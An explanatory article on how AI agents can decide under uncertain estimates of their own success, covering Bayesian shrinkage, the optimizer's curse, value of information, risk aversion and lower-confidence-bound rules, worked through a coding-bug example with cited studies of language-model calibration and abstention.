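# How AI agents should act when uncertain about their own capability or value estimates

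## The estimates an agent needs before it acts

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as fixing a software bug. Most current agents run on a large language model. To choose well, an agent needs to estimate how likely it is to succeed, how much each available action is worth, and what result its users want. It has to form these estimates from limited experience, and any of them can be wrong. Statisticians and economists have long studied how to make decisions using uncertain estimates, and the problem is central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Four answers recur in this literature. An agent can act on its best estimate after correcting it for known errors, act on a deliberately low estimate, plan for the worst case that its evidence allows, or hand the decision to a person.

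### Three options for one bug

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug. A working fix is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0. The agent has a familiar method that fixed 60 of the last 100 similar bugs, and a new method that worked in three of four attempts. It can also pass the bug to an engineer, who will certainly fix it but whose time costs half of what the fix is worth, so this option is worth 0.5.

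The raw averages are 0.60 for the familiar method, 0.75 for the new one and 0.50 for the engineer. An agent that follows the greedy rule takes the option with the highest raw estimate, here the new method, which has the shortest record. One more failure would lower the new method's average from 0.75 to 0.60, but the familiar method's only from 0.600 to 0.594.

The new method may still be a good choice. Three successes in four are some evidence, and a thin record can be a reason to try something. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler with three slot machines. The first has paid out 600 times in 1,000 plays, the second 400 times in 1,000 and the third twice in 5. A greedy gambler, who always plays the machine with the highest estimated payout, plays the first more or less for ever. Yet the third has a probability of about 0.18 of being the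 best, and a gambler with many plays ahead should find out whether it is. The argument depends on those later plays. If the coding agent will meet a thousand more bugs, a failed trial of the new method gives it information that it can use again. If this is the only bug, or if a failure does damage that nobody can undo, the information does little good.

### Putting numbers on a thin record

A prior is a probability distribution over what the agent doesn't know, fixed before it looks at the data. The posterior is that distribution updated with the data. The simplest prior for a success rate is the uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Russo and colleagues describe how to update it by counting. The agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, adds the real ones, and divides successes by the total to estimate the rate. This gives (3 +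 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67, for the new method and 61/102, still 0.60, for the familiar one. The uniform prior lowers the new method's estimate a little, but it remains the higher of the two. A different prior could reverse the order, so the choice of prior matters a good deal when the record is only four attempts long.

A confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The standard exact interval for success rates runs from 0.50 to 0.70 for the familiar method and from 0.19 to 0.99 for the new one. The new method's three successes in four attempts are therefore compatible with a method that fails four times out of five and with one that almost never fails.

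| Option | Record | Raw average | Posterior mean, uniform prior | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| New method | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.19 to 0.99 |
| Engineer | fixed value | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. With a success probability of 0.67, the new method has an expected value of 0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × 0 = 0.67. Regret is the value lost compared with the best available option or a reference policy. If the true success rates are 0.60 for the familiar method and 0.40 for the new one, an agent that chose the new one has a regret of 0.20. The agent cannot calculate this regret in advance because it doesn't have the true rates.

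### Success, value and reward

So far the chance of success and the value of an option have been the same number, because the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. In general the two differ. In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is the reward expected if the agent takes it and then continues as it usually does. *AgentPRM* (2025), a method for scoring the intermediate steps of language-model agents, uses this definition with task success as the reward. The value therefore depends on everything the agent does later, and on how much delay and effort reduce the reward. In a test set-up in *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), a language model receives with each question an estimate of its chance of answering correctly from memory and another of its chance after looking up a relevant text. Looking something up takes one step, and every step multiplies the reward by a discount factor.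 If the chances are 0.5 and 0.7 and the factor is 0.6, looking up the text raises the probability of success but lowers the value of the option from 0.5 to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

The reward function, the rule that turns outcomes into scores, can also be wrong. The coding agent's record of 60 fixes in 100 presumably counts patches that passed the project's automatic tests. The project's owner might have rejected 12 of those 60 because they silenced an error message without fixing the fault. In that case, the familiar method's success rate by the owner's standard is 0.48, and the engineer becomes the better choice. An agent that relied on the test results would choose badly even though it had estimated its chance of passing the tests quite accurately.

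*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) makes these distinctions finer for robots and other planning systems. It divides a machine's self-confidence into five factors: the outcomes it expects, the quality of its planner, the validity of its model and data, the fit between its goal and the user's intent, and its past experience. The paper shows how to compute the first two and discusses the other three as hard open problems. An agent can simulate its plan a thousand times and count the successes, but every simulation uses the goal it was given, so the count can't show whether that goal matches the user's intent.

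### Chance and ignorance

Some uncertainty remains however much an agent learns. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but can look up the word in a dictionary. Uncertainty about the coin toss is called aleatoric, and uncertainty about the word, which learning can remove, is called epistemic. An estimate can involve both. A weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% from hardly any data. The familiar method is like the first forecast, and the new method is like the second.

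The distinction between uncertainty from ignorance and uncertainty from chance may make no difference to an agent that must make a single choice immediately. Bayesian statisticians often argue this, because the posterior mean already includes both kinds. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the distinction begins to matter once the agent can delay, refuse or look for more information. Gathering information makes sense when the uncertainty comes from ignorance, but it is wasted effort when the outcome is pure chance.

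The split between chance and ignorance depends on the model in use. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes this point with examples from measurement. Suppose the 100 old bugs were 50 easy ones, of which the familiar method fixed 45, and 50 hard ones, of which it fixed 15. An agent that cannot tell the two types apart would give the method a 0.6 chance of fixing any bug. If it could tell them apart, it would give the method a 0.9 chance on an easy bug and a 0.3 chance on a hard one, so much of what looked like chance was ignorance about the type of bug.

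The same bugs show the difference between calibration and discrimination. An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match outcomes, so that about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance succeed. An agent that assigns 0.6 to every bug is perfectly calibrated here, and so is one that assigns 0.9 to easy bugs and 0.3 to hard ones. An agent discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the tasks that succeed. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The first agent scores 0.5, no better than chance, while the second scores 0.81. Discrimination also improves the agent's decisions. If the only options are the familiar method and the engineer, the first agent attempts every bug and averages 0.60 per bug, while the second attempts the easy bugs,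 hands over the hard ones, and averages 0.70.

Textbooks commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition conflicts with the field's usual measure of it. In his counterexample, a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from a region where the labels are coin tosses unrelated to the bit, but the agent must predict a label in another region, where the label equals the bit. A million more examples from the first region would leave the prediction at even odds, while one example from the second would settle it. In some of his constructions, more data of the old kind even increase the uncertainty. Whether an agent can reduce its uncertainty therefore depends on where it can get new data. Similarly, more test runs will not resolve the coding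 agent's doubt about the owner's wishes, but asking the owner might.

### When an attempt pays

Let p be the probability of success, G the gain from succeeding and L the loss from failing, both measured from the value of not trying. An attempt then has an expected value of p × G − (1 − p) × L, against 0 for leaving the task alone. It pays when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (G + L) > L, and so

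p > L/(G + L).

In the bug example, not trying means calling the engineer, which is worth 0.5. Success gains 0.5 over that and failure loses 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5, and both methods' raw averages are above it. If a faulty patch would also take down a live service, failure might be worth −2. The gain is still 0.5, but the loss is now 2.5, so the threshold rises to 2.5/3, or 0.83. Neither method reaches that, so the agent should call the engineer, even though its estimates haven't changed.

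When the possible loss is severe, an agent also needs a more precise estimate than most records can support. If a failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold for acting is a 0.99 chance of success. It takes about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is above that.

Several recent tests of language models use the formula. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models coding contracts that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one, which puts the threshold at 0.5. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula in reverse. It chooses a confidence threshold t, then deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3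 at 0.75 (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and 9 at 0.9.

Stating the rule does not ensure that a model follows it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points and found that models still answered almost everything. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested a rule that scores a right answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, which matches the engineer's offer when t is 0.5. Across 12 checkpoints of small open models, adding one line that named "I abstain" as a permitted reply raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Larger models may do better. Moon cites a test by Kalai's group in which four frontier models abstained more as t rose, though at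 thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than a model that never answers.

Barkan and colleagues report that models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, which seems to conflict with this. However, the stakes in their contracts never changed. Models probably keep to a fairly consistent threshold but fail to adjust it when the stakes change, which would explain both results.

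Wang and colleagues also applied the formula mechanically to each model's stated confidence, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. On a set of very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models, but all ten still scored below zero, the score for answering nothing. The formula was correct, but the models' stated confidence was too high. This fault is common in current agents, and a separate section covers it.

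### Risk aversion and pessimism

An agent that hands over a job it would probably have finished may be risk-averse or pessimistic, and an observer can't tell which from the handover alone. A risk-averse agent dislikes variable outcomes and will accept a lower average outcome to avoid them, even when it knows the exact odds. A pessimistic agent may be indifferent to variability but bases its choices on a deliberately low estimate, such as the bottom of a confidence interval.

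Economists model risk aversion with a utility curve that flattens as outcomes improve. With a square-root curve, for example, the engineer's sure 0.5 has a utility of about 0.71, while success and failure keep their utilities of 1 and 0, so the agent attempts the bug only if p is above 0.71. Even if a million past attempts show that the familiar method works 60% of the time, this agent will still call the engineer. A pessimist with the same evidence subtracts almost nothing from its estimate, so it compares 0.60 with 0.50 and attempts the bug.

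Risk aversion also doesn't help an agent choose between the two methods. The outcome of each is either 1 or 0, so any agent that prefers success to failure ranks them by probability of success, whatever the shape of its utility curve. Using the raw averages, even an extremely risk-averse agent prefers the new method to the familiar one. Anyone who thinks four attempts are too few to justify that preference should revise the estimate of 0.75.

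Recording both an agent's estimate and its decision lets an observer distinguish a biased estimate from a biased attitude to risk. Barkan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 a series of nine contracts to accept or decline. Over the series, the model cut its acceptance rate to about half, which is the share it would have accepted with perfect foresight. Its stated chance of success fell only a little and stayed too high. They interpreted this difference as strong risk aversion. The model's profits rose, so its risk aversion was partly offsetting its overconfidence, but this might not hold if the stakes changed.

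The agent with the bug has to answer two questions before it chooses. The first is which decision rule to use when one estimate, 0.60, is based on a hundred attempts and the other, 0.75, is based on four. The second is what justifies those estimates at all, when the record is short, the tests may not measure what the owner wants, and the agent may have been the only judge of its work so far.

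## Acting on the best estimate after correcting it

The familiar method has a raw average of 0.60 and the new one 0.75. To choose between them, an agent can try to maximize expected value, as a greedy agent does, but first correct its estimates for how little data supports them. Defenders of this rule argue that a properly corrected estimate needs no further caution. If the corrected estimates are right on average, an agent that takes an option valued at 0.50 over one valued at 0.59 to be safe gives up 0.09 on average. Its users may hate a bad failure more than they like a good fix, but the agent can include that dislike in the value it assigns to the failure. Lowering its estimates as well would count the same worry twice.

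### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose an agent compares ten options, each with a true value of 0. Its estimates contain random errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent picks the highest, which is the one with the highest error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each estimate has a 0.933 probability of being below 1.5. The probability that all ten are below 1.5 is 0.933 to the tenth power, or 0.50, so the highest estimate exceeds 1.5 about half the time. The highest estimate averages 1.54, although the option the agent picks has a true value of 0.

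Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved that it occurs even when the options differ in true value. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and that estimate equals the option's true value on average. The chosen option can't be worth more than the best one. So the chosen option's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher whenever errors can change the choice.

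The average overestimate grows with the number of options, from 0.85 for three to 1.54 for ten and about 2 for thirty. It shrinks slowly as the true values move apart. When three options lie one standard deviation of noise apart, an agent picks the best one 73% of the time and still overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction because of an error in their simulation.

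An agent can choose the right option and still overestimate its value, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). Among ten equally noisy estimates, the option with the highest is still the best guess. The inflated estimate becomes a problem when the agent uses it for something other than making that choice. Gelman describes a decision tree in which chance first puts someone in one of several situations, each with a choice between two options. Taking the option with the higher estimate in each situation is sensible, but averaging those winning estimates overstates the value of the whole tree. A planning agent can make the same mistake if it values a plan by the highest estimate at every later step. A plan with many later choices will then look too good compared with a sure alternative that has none.

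### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

The remedy in Smith and Winkler's paper is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior. Suppose that true values vary between options around an average m with standard deviation τ. Each estimate V is the true value μ plus an error with standard deviation σ, and both distributions are normal. Once the agent has seen V, Bayes' rule makes the probability of any given μ proportional to

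exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²) × exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ²).

The most probable μ is the one that makes the two squared terms as small as possible in total. Setting the derivative to zero gives (V − μ)/σ² = (μ − m)/τ², and solving for μ gives

μ = m + b(V − m), where b = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The posterior is also a normal distribution, so its peak is its mean. The agent keeps a fraction b of the distance between the estimate and the prior average, with b near 1 when the estimate is precise and near 0 when it is noisy.

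In the example with ten worthless options, the true values don't vary, so τ and b are both 0 and every estimate correctly shrinks to 0. If the true values varied with a standard deviation of 1, b would be 0.5. The highest raw estimate would then average 2.18, and the option with that estimate would be worth 1.09 on average. The agent would pick the same option with or without the correction. But if it were also offered a guaranteed 1.5, it would take that only if it used the corrected estimates.

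Choosing the option with the highest estimate introduces bias when the estimates are raw, but not when they are corrected. Raw estimates are unbiased for a given set of true values, which the agent doesn't know when it chooses. The corrected estimate, or posterior mean, is the average true value across all the cases in which the agent would see the same raw estimates. The agent chooses using only those estimates, so its choice doesn't change that average. *AISC team report*, from the 2023 research programme AI Safety Camp, gives the proof, which requires the agent's beliefs to match the process that generates the values and errors.

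The formula can remove much of a measured gain. *SAGE* (2026), a method in which an agent searches for better prompts, reports a total improvement of 29.4% from chaining together the gains measured in each cycle. Its developers call this figure optimistically biased because each cycle kept the variant that measured best. The measurement noise was larger than the estimated spread of the true effects, so b was below one half.

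When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change the choice. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on each box shows the true number of coins plus an error, which is the difference between two dice rolls. One box has one-sided dice, so its label of 50 is exact. The other nine have 20-sided dice, and their labels range from 36 to 60. Someone who picks the highest label takes the box marked 60 and gets only 45 coins, the number in each of those nine boxes.

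The labels alone provide enough information to avoid this mistake. The nine noisy labels have an average of 48.6 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 71.5. The two 20-sided dice account for 66.5 of that variance, which leaves 5 for real differences between the boxes. So b is 5/71.5, or 0.07, and the box marked 60 should hold about 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4 = 49.4 coins. The box with exactly 50 coins is therefore a slightly better choice. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, because the data on all the options supply the prior for each one.

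### The three options again

Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so the usual prior for them is a Beta distribution. The uniform prior is Beta(1,1), and Beta(5,5) adds five imaginary successes and five failures instead of one of each. Its mean is 0.5, and it puts 95% of its probability between 0.21 and 0.79, so it suits an agent that has seen many methods and knows that few of them succeed almost always or almost never. With this prior the familiar method scores 65/110, or 0.591, and the new one 8/14, or 0.571. The ranking reverses without any safety margin being subtracted, because the estimate keeps 100/110 of the distance between the familiar method's observed success rate and 0.5, but only 4/14 of that distance for the new method.

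| Prior | Familiar method | New method | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw average) | 0.600 | 0.750 | New |
| Beta(1,1), uniform | 0.598 | 0.667 | New |
| Beta(5,5) | 0.591 | 0.571 | Familiar |
| Beta(7,3) | 0.609 | 0.714 | New |

When the prior has equal numbers of imaginary successes and failures, the best choice changes at about 3.3 of each. The last row has as many imaginary attempts as Beta(5,5), but it describes an agent whose methods have usually worked 70% of the time, so that agent should try the new method. Because the choice depends on the prior, an agent needs a reason for the one it uses, and the best reason is a record of how other methods performed.

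Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-Agent*, use Beta priors to estimate the success rates of skills, the written instructions that a language-model agent reuses from task to task. They also derive when shrinkage improves these estimates. Shrinkage biases an estimate towards the prior average but reduces the variance that comes from a short record. For a Beta(5,5) prior and four attempts, their formula gives shrinkage a lower expected squared error than the raw average if the true success rate is between 0.22 and 0.78, and a higher one outside that range.

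They then tested a somewhat more elaborate posterior against raw success rates on 40 financial reasoning tasks. On their own software, the Bayesian version solved 28 tasks with each of two DeepSeek models, while the raw-rate version solved 15 and 18. On another agent framework, both versions solved 21 tasks with one model, and the Bayesian version solved 26 with the other, compared with 23 for the raw-rate version. Many of the raw-rate runs on their own software stopped before producing a valid answer, so the quality of the estimates probably doesn't explain all of the large gap there.

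### Paying for information

So far the agent has chosen as if no more bugs would follow this one. With the Beta(5,5) prior, trying the new method once lowers the expected value on this bug by 0.591 − 0.571, or about 0.02. But the agent can use the result on later bugs. The trial succeeds with a probability of 0.571, and a success raises the new method's estimate to 9/15, or 0.600. The agent should then switch, and it gains 0.009 on each later bug. A failure lowers the estimate to 8/15, or 0.533, and the agent goes back to the familiar method. The expected gain per later bug is 0.571 × 0.009, or about 0.005, so the trial is worthwhile if at least four more bugs will follow.

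Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, meaning the expected improvement in a choice from learning something before making it. If the agent could learn the new method's exact success rate and switch whenever that rate was higher, it would gain about 0.04 fixes per bug, or some 40 fixes over a thousand bugs. A single trial captures only part of that gain, and no programme of trials can be worth more than all of it, which limits how much effort the agent should put into testing.

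An agent that maximizes expected value over its whole future therefore needs no separate instruction to explore, or to stop exploring when a failure would do serious damage. If a faulty patch would take down a live service, an outcome valued at −2, then trying the new method has an expected value of 0.571 × 1 − 0.429 × 2, or −0.29, compared with 0.5 for the engineer. The agent would look for safer ways to get information, perhaps by running the patch on a copy of the service or asking the engineer to read it first.

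Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that agents work this way. They would leave the language model unchanged and add a controller that keeps a probability for each of the few facts that matter to the decision, such as whether the current code would pass all its tests. The controller would call another tool or model only when the expected improvement exceeded the cost. They give worked designs but no performance results, and they accept that simple prompting does well when tasks are short and mistakes are easy to fix.

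### Caution that comes from the prior

On the Bayesian view, a sound prior already supplies the extra caution an agent seems to need in an unfamiliar situation. For example, a live service works because people have spent a long time adjusting it, and most untested changes would make it worse. An agent that knows this starts with a low estimate of any such change's value and needs good evidence to raise it.

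Suppose that untested changes to the service have an average value of −1, with a standard deviation of 1, and that leaving the service alone is worth 0. The agent estimates that a particular change is worth +2. If it has tried the change on an accurate copy of the service, its estimate might have an error of only 0.5. Then b is 0.8, the corrected value is −1 + 0.8 × 3 = 1.4, and the agent should make the change. If the estimate comes from reasoning about a part of the system it has never seen, the error might be 2. The same rule then gives a b of 0.2 and a corrected value of −0.4, so the agent should leave the service alone because its estimate is too uncertain.

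The argument also applies to plans with much larger effects. People have spent centuries shaping the world to suit themselves, so a random rearrangement of it would almost certainly be bad for them. An agent that starts from this fact will expect any plan that leads far from known conditions to be harmful, perhaps disastrously, until it has strong evidence otherwise. By the same reasoning, the agent should be bolder when a change can do little further harm, such as when the service is already down. A general habit of pessimism would keep it from trying the change.

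Some theory supports the view that no fixed degree of caution suits every problem. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares rules for choosing an option using only a fixed set of past data. The rules score each option by its average, its average plus a margin, or its average minus a margin (a lower confidence bound). In the worst case, all three come within a logarithmic factor of the lowest achievable regret. But any rule that does as well as possible on one problem does far worse than some alternative on another. Subtracting a margin works well if the data cover at least one good option thoroughly, and adding one works well if they cover all the bad options. Subtracting did best on most of the paper's simulated problems with many options, so pessimism may still be a good default for an agent that knows nothing about its problem.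 A Bayesian would reply that agents usually know something about their problem and can use that knowledge by putting it in a prior.

### When the prior is wrong

In the live-service example, the agent's caution came from the prior average of −1. With a prior average of 0, the poorly supported estimate of +2 would shrink to +0.4, and the agent would make the change. A defender of this approach has to explain why the agent's prior would be right.

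AI alignment researcher Abram Demski raised this objection in *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?*. The optimizer's curse is one form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking a goal once someone optimizes hard for the measure. Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats the curse. The proof that corrected estimates are right on average assumes that the prior is objectively correct. Many Bayesian guarantees need only realizability, the weaker assumption that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. But an agent is a small part of a complicated world, so all its hypotheses may well be false. It can then repeatedly find its estimates too high, update correctly each time, and still overestimate.

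The coding agent could easily fall into this. Suppose it moves to a project where every bug is the hard type, which the familiar method fixes only 30% of the time. Its model has one success rate for all bugs, and no single rate fits both projects. The long record that made the familiar method look safe now slows the agent's learning. It starts by expecting a success rate of 0.591. After four straight failures it still expects 65/114, or 0.570, and it would need 21 straight failures before it preferred the engineer.

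The Bayesian reply is to widen the model with a hierarchical prior, which gives each project its own success rate and treats those rates as draws from a broader distribution that the agent also learns. If earlier projects had an average rate of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the prior for a new project is Beta(3,2). The agent still expects a rate of 0.6 when it starts the project, but after two failures the agent lowers its estimate to 3/7, or about 0.43, and calls the engineer.

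This works well for organizations that make the same type of decision many times. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, study online experiments at Meta, where the same data are often used to pick the winning version of a product and to measure its effect. They warn that Bayesian estimates depend on the choice of prior, arguably more than usual when the same data were used to pick the winner. Their method learns a prior from data and then adjusts the amount of shrinkage to each experiment. In a later paper of the same title, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report less bias than with existing methods, in simulations and in real tests at Meta, even when the model's assumptions were substantially wrong.

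Stuart Armstrong, whose work Demski was criticizing, agreed that realizability is necessary. He proposed making the set of hypotheses large enough that its designers could be confident they had missed nothing. Demski replied that, in practice, an agent may have to manage without such a set.

### Where a wider model stops helping

An agent using a hierarchical prior needs earlier cases to estimate how much new ones vary. After only two projects it can't predict much about the third, and for a decision without precedent it has only its designers' guess. Demski proposes that agents correct their estimates by their track record, lowering them if past estimates were usually too high. A search for the best option tends to find extreme values, and he concedes that the correction gives little protection there because an agent has rarely met such values before.

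The size of the search therefore matters as much as the quality of the model, because a prior that is good enough for comparing a few plans can fail when an agent compares many. Suppose a model is accurate except for one plan in every 10,000, which it overrates by ten standard deviations. An agent that compares ten plans has about one chance in a thousand of encountering an overrated plan, while an agent that compares a million will encounter about a hundred. The best of the million-plan agent's correctly rated plans will score about 4.9 standard deviations above average, so the agent will almost certainly choose an overrated plan instead.

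A related problem arises when the size of the error varies from option to option and the agent doesn't know how large each error is. In the cases the AISC team worked through, the expected true value was highest at moderate scores. It fell back towards the prior average at very high scores, because these were more likely to come from a large error than from a very good option. An agent that knew this would choose an option with a moderate score, while one that assumed all errors were the same size would shrink every score by the same fraction and still choose the highest.

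Adding a second prior over the ways the first might be wrong probably doesn't solve this. The AISC team reasons that an agent's estimated posterior approximates the ideal one, and that a distribution over its possible faults would also be an approximation and could fail in the same way. If the second prior did improve the estimates, the agent must have left some of its knowledge out of the first. The team calls this an intuition and has no proof, but it is hard to see where the missing knowledge would come from.

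Evidence can be misleading in the same way. Suppose an agent gives a patch even odds of being correct, and two reviewing models, each right 80% of the time, both approve it. If their errors are independent, the odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If the second model always agrees with the first because they had the same training, its approval adds no information, and the probability is 0.80. The threshold for a patch that could take down the live service was 0.83, so wrongly assuming independence would change the decision. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They recommend updating more slowly than Bayes' rule prescribes, recalibrating against measured outcomes, and handing over the decision when the agent's confidence is fragile. These measures are sensible, but they add caution from outside the model, which a correct prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

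The Bayesian reply is weakest when a mistake is irreversible. The hierarchical agent learned that its new project was harder by producing two failed patches, which is acceptable when a failed patch wastes only an hour. If the first failure destroys the only copy of a customer's data, the agent learns this too late to prevent the loss. And if the agent's model leaves out a possible disaster, it effectively assigns that disaster zero probability, so the agent's choice ignores the loss however large it is. An agent that suspects such gaps needs to protect itself before the data arrive, for example by subtracting a margin from its estimates or choosing a plan that would still be acceptable in the worst case its evidence allows.

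## Choosing by a lower confidence bound

An agent that doubts its prior can choose by a lower confidence bound (LCB), a figure that an option's true value probably exceeds. To compute it, the agent averages the option's observed results and subtracts a penalty that shrinks as observations accumulate. It then picks the option with the highest bound. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that an average of few results is volatile, so an agent should treat it more conservatively. The monograph presents the rule for offline learning, in which an agent has a fixed set of past data and cannot collect more.

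The rule needs no prior over the options' values. The agent has to choose a confidence level instead, and this choice can change its decision just as a prior can.

### Deriving the penalty

Suppose an agent averages n independent results, each between 0 and 1 with a true mean of μ. The agent needs the probability that this average exceeds μ by ε or more.

Let S be the sum of the n deviations from μ. The average is too high by at least ε when S ≥ nε, which for any positive number λ is the same as exp(λS) ≥ exp(λnε). Markov's inequality limits how often this can happen, because a quantity that is never negative reaches a level c with a probability of at most its mean divided by c. For results between 0 and 1, the mean of exp(λS) is at most exp(nλ²/8), a fact known as Hoeffding's lemma. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). This is smallest when λ = 4ε, which gives Hoeffding's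 inequality:

P(average − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the penalty:

ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Four times as much data halves the penalty, while moving from 95% to 99% confidence raises it by only 24%. To have the same confidence that the bounds on k options all hold at once, the agent can replace δ with δ/k, because the chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the separate chances. For 100 observations at 95% confidence, this raises the penalty from 0.122 for one option to 0.136 for two and 0.223 for a thousand.

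### The three options under the rule

At 95% confidence, the penalty is 0.122 for the familiar method, which has 100 attempts, and 0.612 for the new one, which has four. The resulting lower bounds, 0.478 and 0.138, are both below the engineer's value of 0.50, which is certain and needs no penalty, so the agent hands over the bug. At 80% confidence, the familiar method's bound rises to 0.510, so the agent attempts the fix with that method.

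| Option | Raw average | 80% bound, Hoeffding | 95% bound, Hoeffding | 95% bound, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 0.600 | 0.510 | 0.478 | 0.513 |
| New method | 0.750 | 0.301 | 0.138 | 0.249 |
| Engineer | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Choice | New | Familiar | Engineer | Familiar |

With Hoeffding's penalty, the agent calls the engineer at confidence levels above about 86%, uses the familiar method between about 25% and 86%, and uses the new method only below about 25%. The agent can't determine the right level from the data. If the familiar method works 60% of the time, an agent that uses a 95% confidence level loses an average of 0.10 per bug by calling the engineer.

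The choice of inequality also matters, as the last column of the table shows. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any results between 0 and 1, so it must allow for the most variable ones. An exact calculation for successes and failures gives the familiar method a 95% lower bound of 0.513, and the agent no longer hands over. The difference is larger for very reliable methods. To be 95% confident that a method's success rate is above 0.99, the agent needs about 300 straight successes with the exact calculation and about 15,000 with Hoeffding's penalty.

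*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (Yin and Wang, 2021) applies the same idea to tasks with many steps. The method starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it estimates each action's reward plus the value of what follows, subtracts a penalty, and keeps the action with the highest result. A simpler version bases the penalty only on the length of the task and the number of observations. Yin and Wang's version also uses the observed variance, so it subtracts less where outcomes are predictable. In a fully deterministic system, this makes the remaining error fall in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

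### What the rule guarantees

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem on which the greedy rule fails even though the data are good. One option always gives a reward of 0.5. Every other option gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.25. The data consist mostly of trials of the best option, with a few trials of the others.

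Suppose the record has 920 trials of the good option and one trial of each of 80 others. At least one of the 80 almost certainly paid 1 on its only trial, so a greedy agent picks an option worth 0.25. More data won't help if it also adds more options with only one trial each. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any record of at least 500 results, there is a problem in which the best option supplies about 91% of the data and the greedy rule still loses almost 0.3 on average. Their LCB rule, which uses a somewhat larger penalty than the one above, would score the good option at about 0.42 and every option whose only trial paid 1 below zero.

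The guarantee behind this takes only a few lines. Write b for an option's penalty, and suppose that every option's true value lies within b of its average. Then:

- the chosen option is worth at least its own lower bound;
- its lower bound is at least as high as the best option's, because the agent chose it;
- the best option's lower bound is at most 2b below its true value, where b is the best option's penalty.

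The agent therefore loses at most twice the best option's penalty. This bound doesn't depend on the other options' penalties, so even many barely tried alternatives raise it only slightly, through the logarithm of k in the penalty.

Rashidinejad and colleagues express this with a coverage coefficient C*. If the best option makes up at least a share 1/C* of N records, the expected loss is on the order of √(C*/N), ignoring logarithms. With 10,000 records, 20 options and a best option that accounts for a tenth of the data, their bound limits the loss to 0.16 with 90% probability. A hundred times as many records would reduce the bound to 0.016. The same argument works for any well-recorded option, so the agent does nearly as well as the best of those. This is all that the bound guarantees if the best option overall is missing from the data.

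The proof of the result on average loss uses δ = 1/N. This value makes the proof work, but it is stricter than many users would want and may not suit a particular agent. On the bug data, it would lower the familiar method's bound to 0.42, and the agent would send the bug to the engineer.

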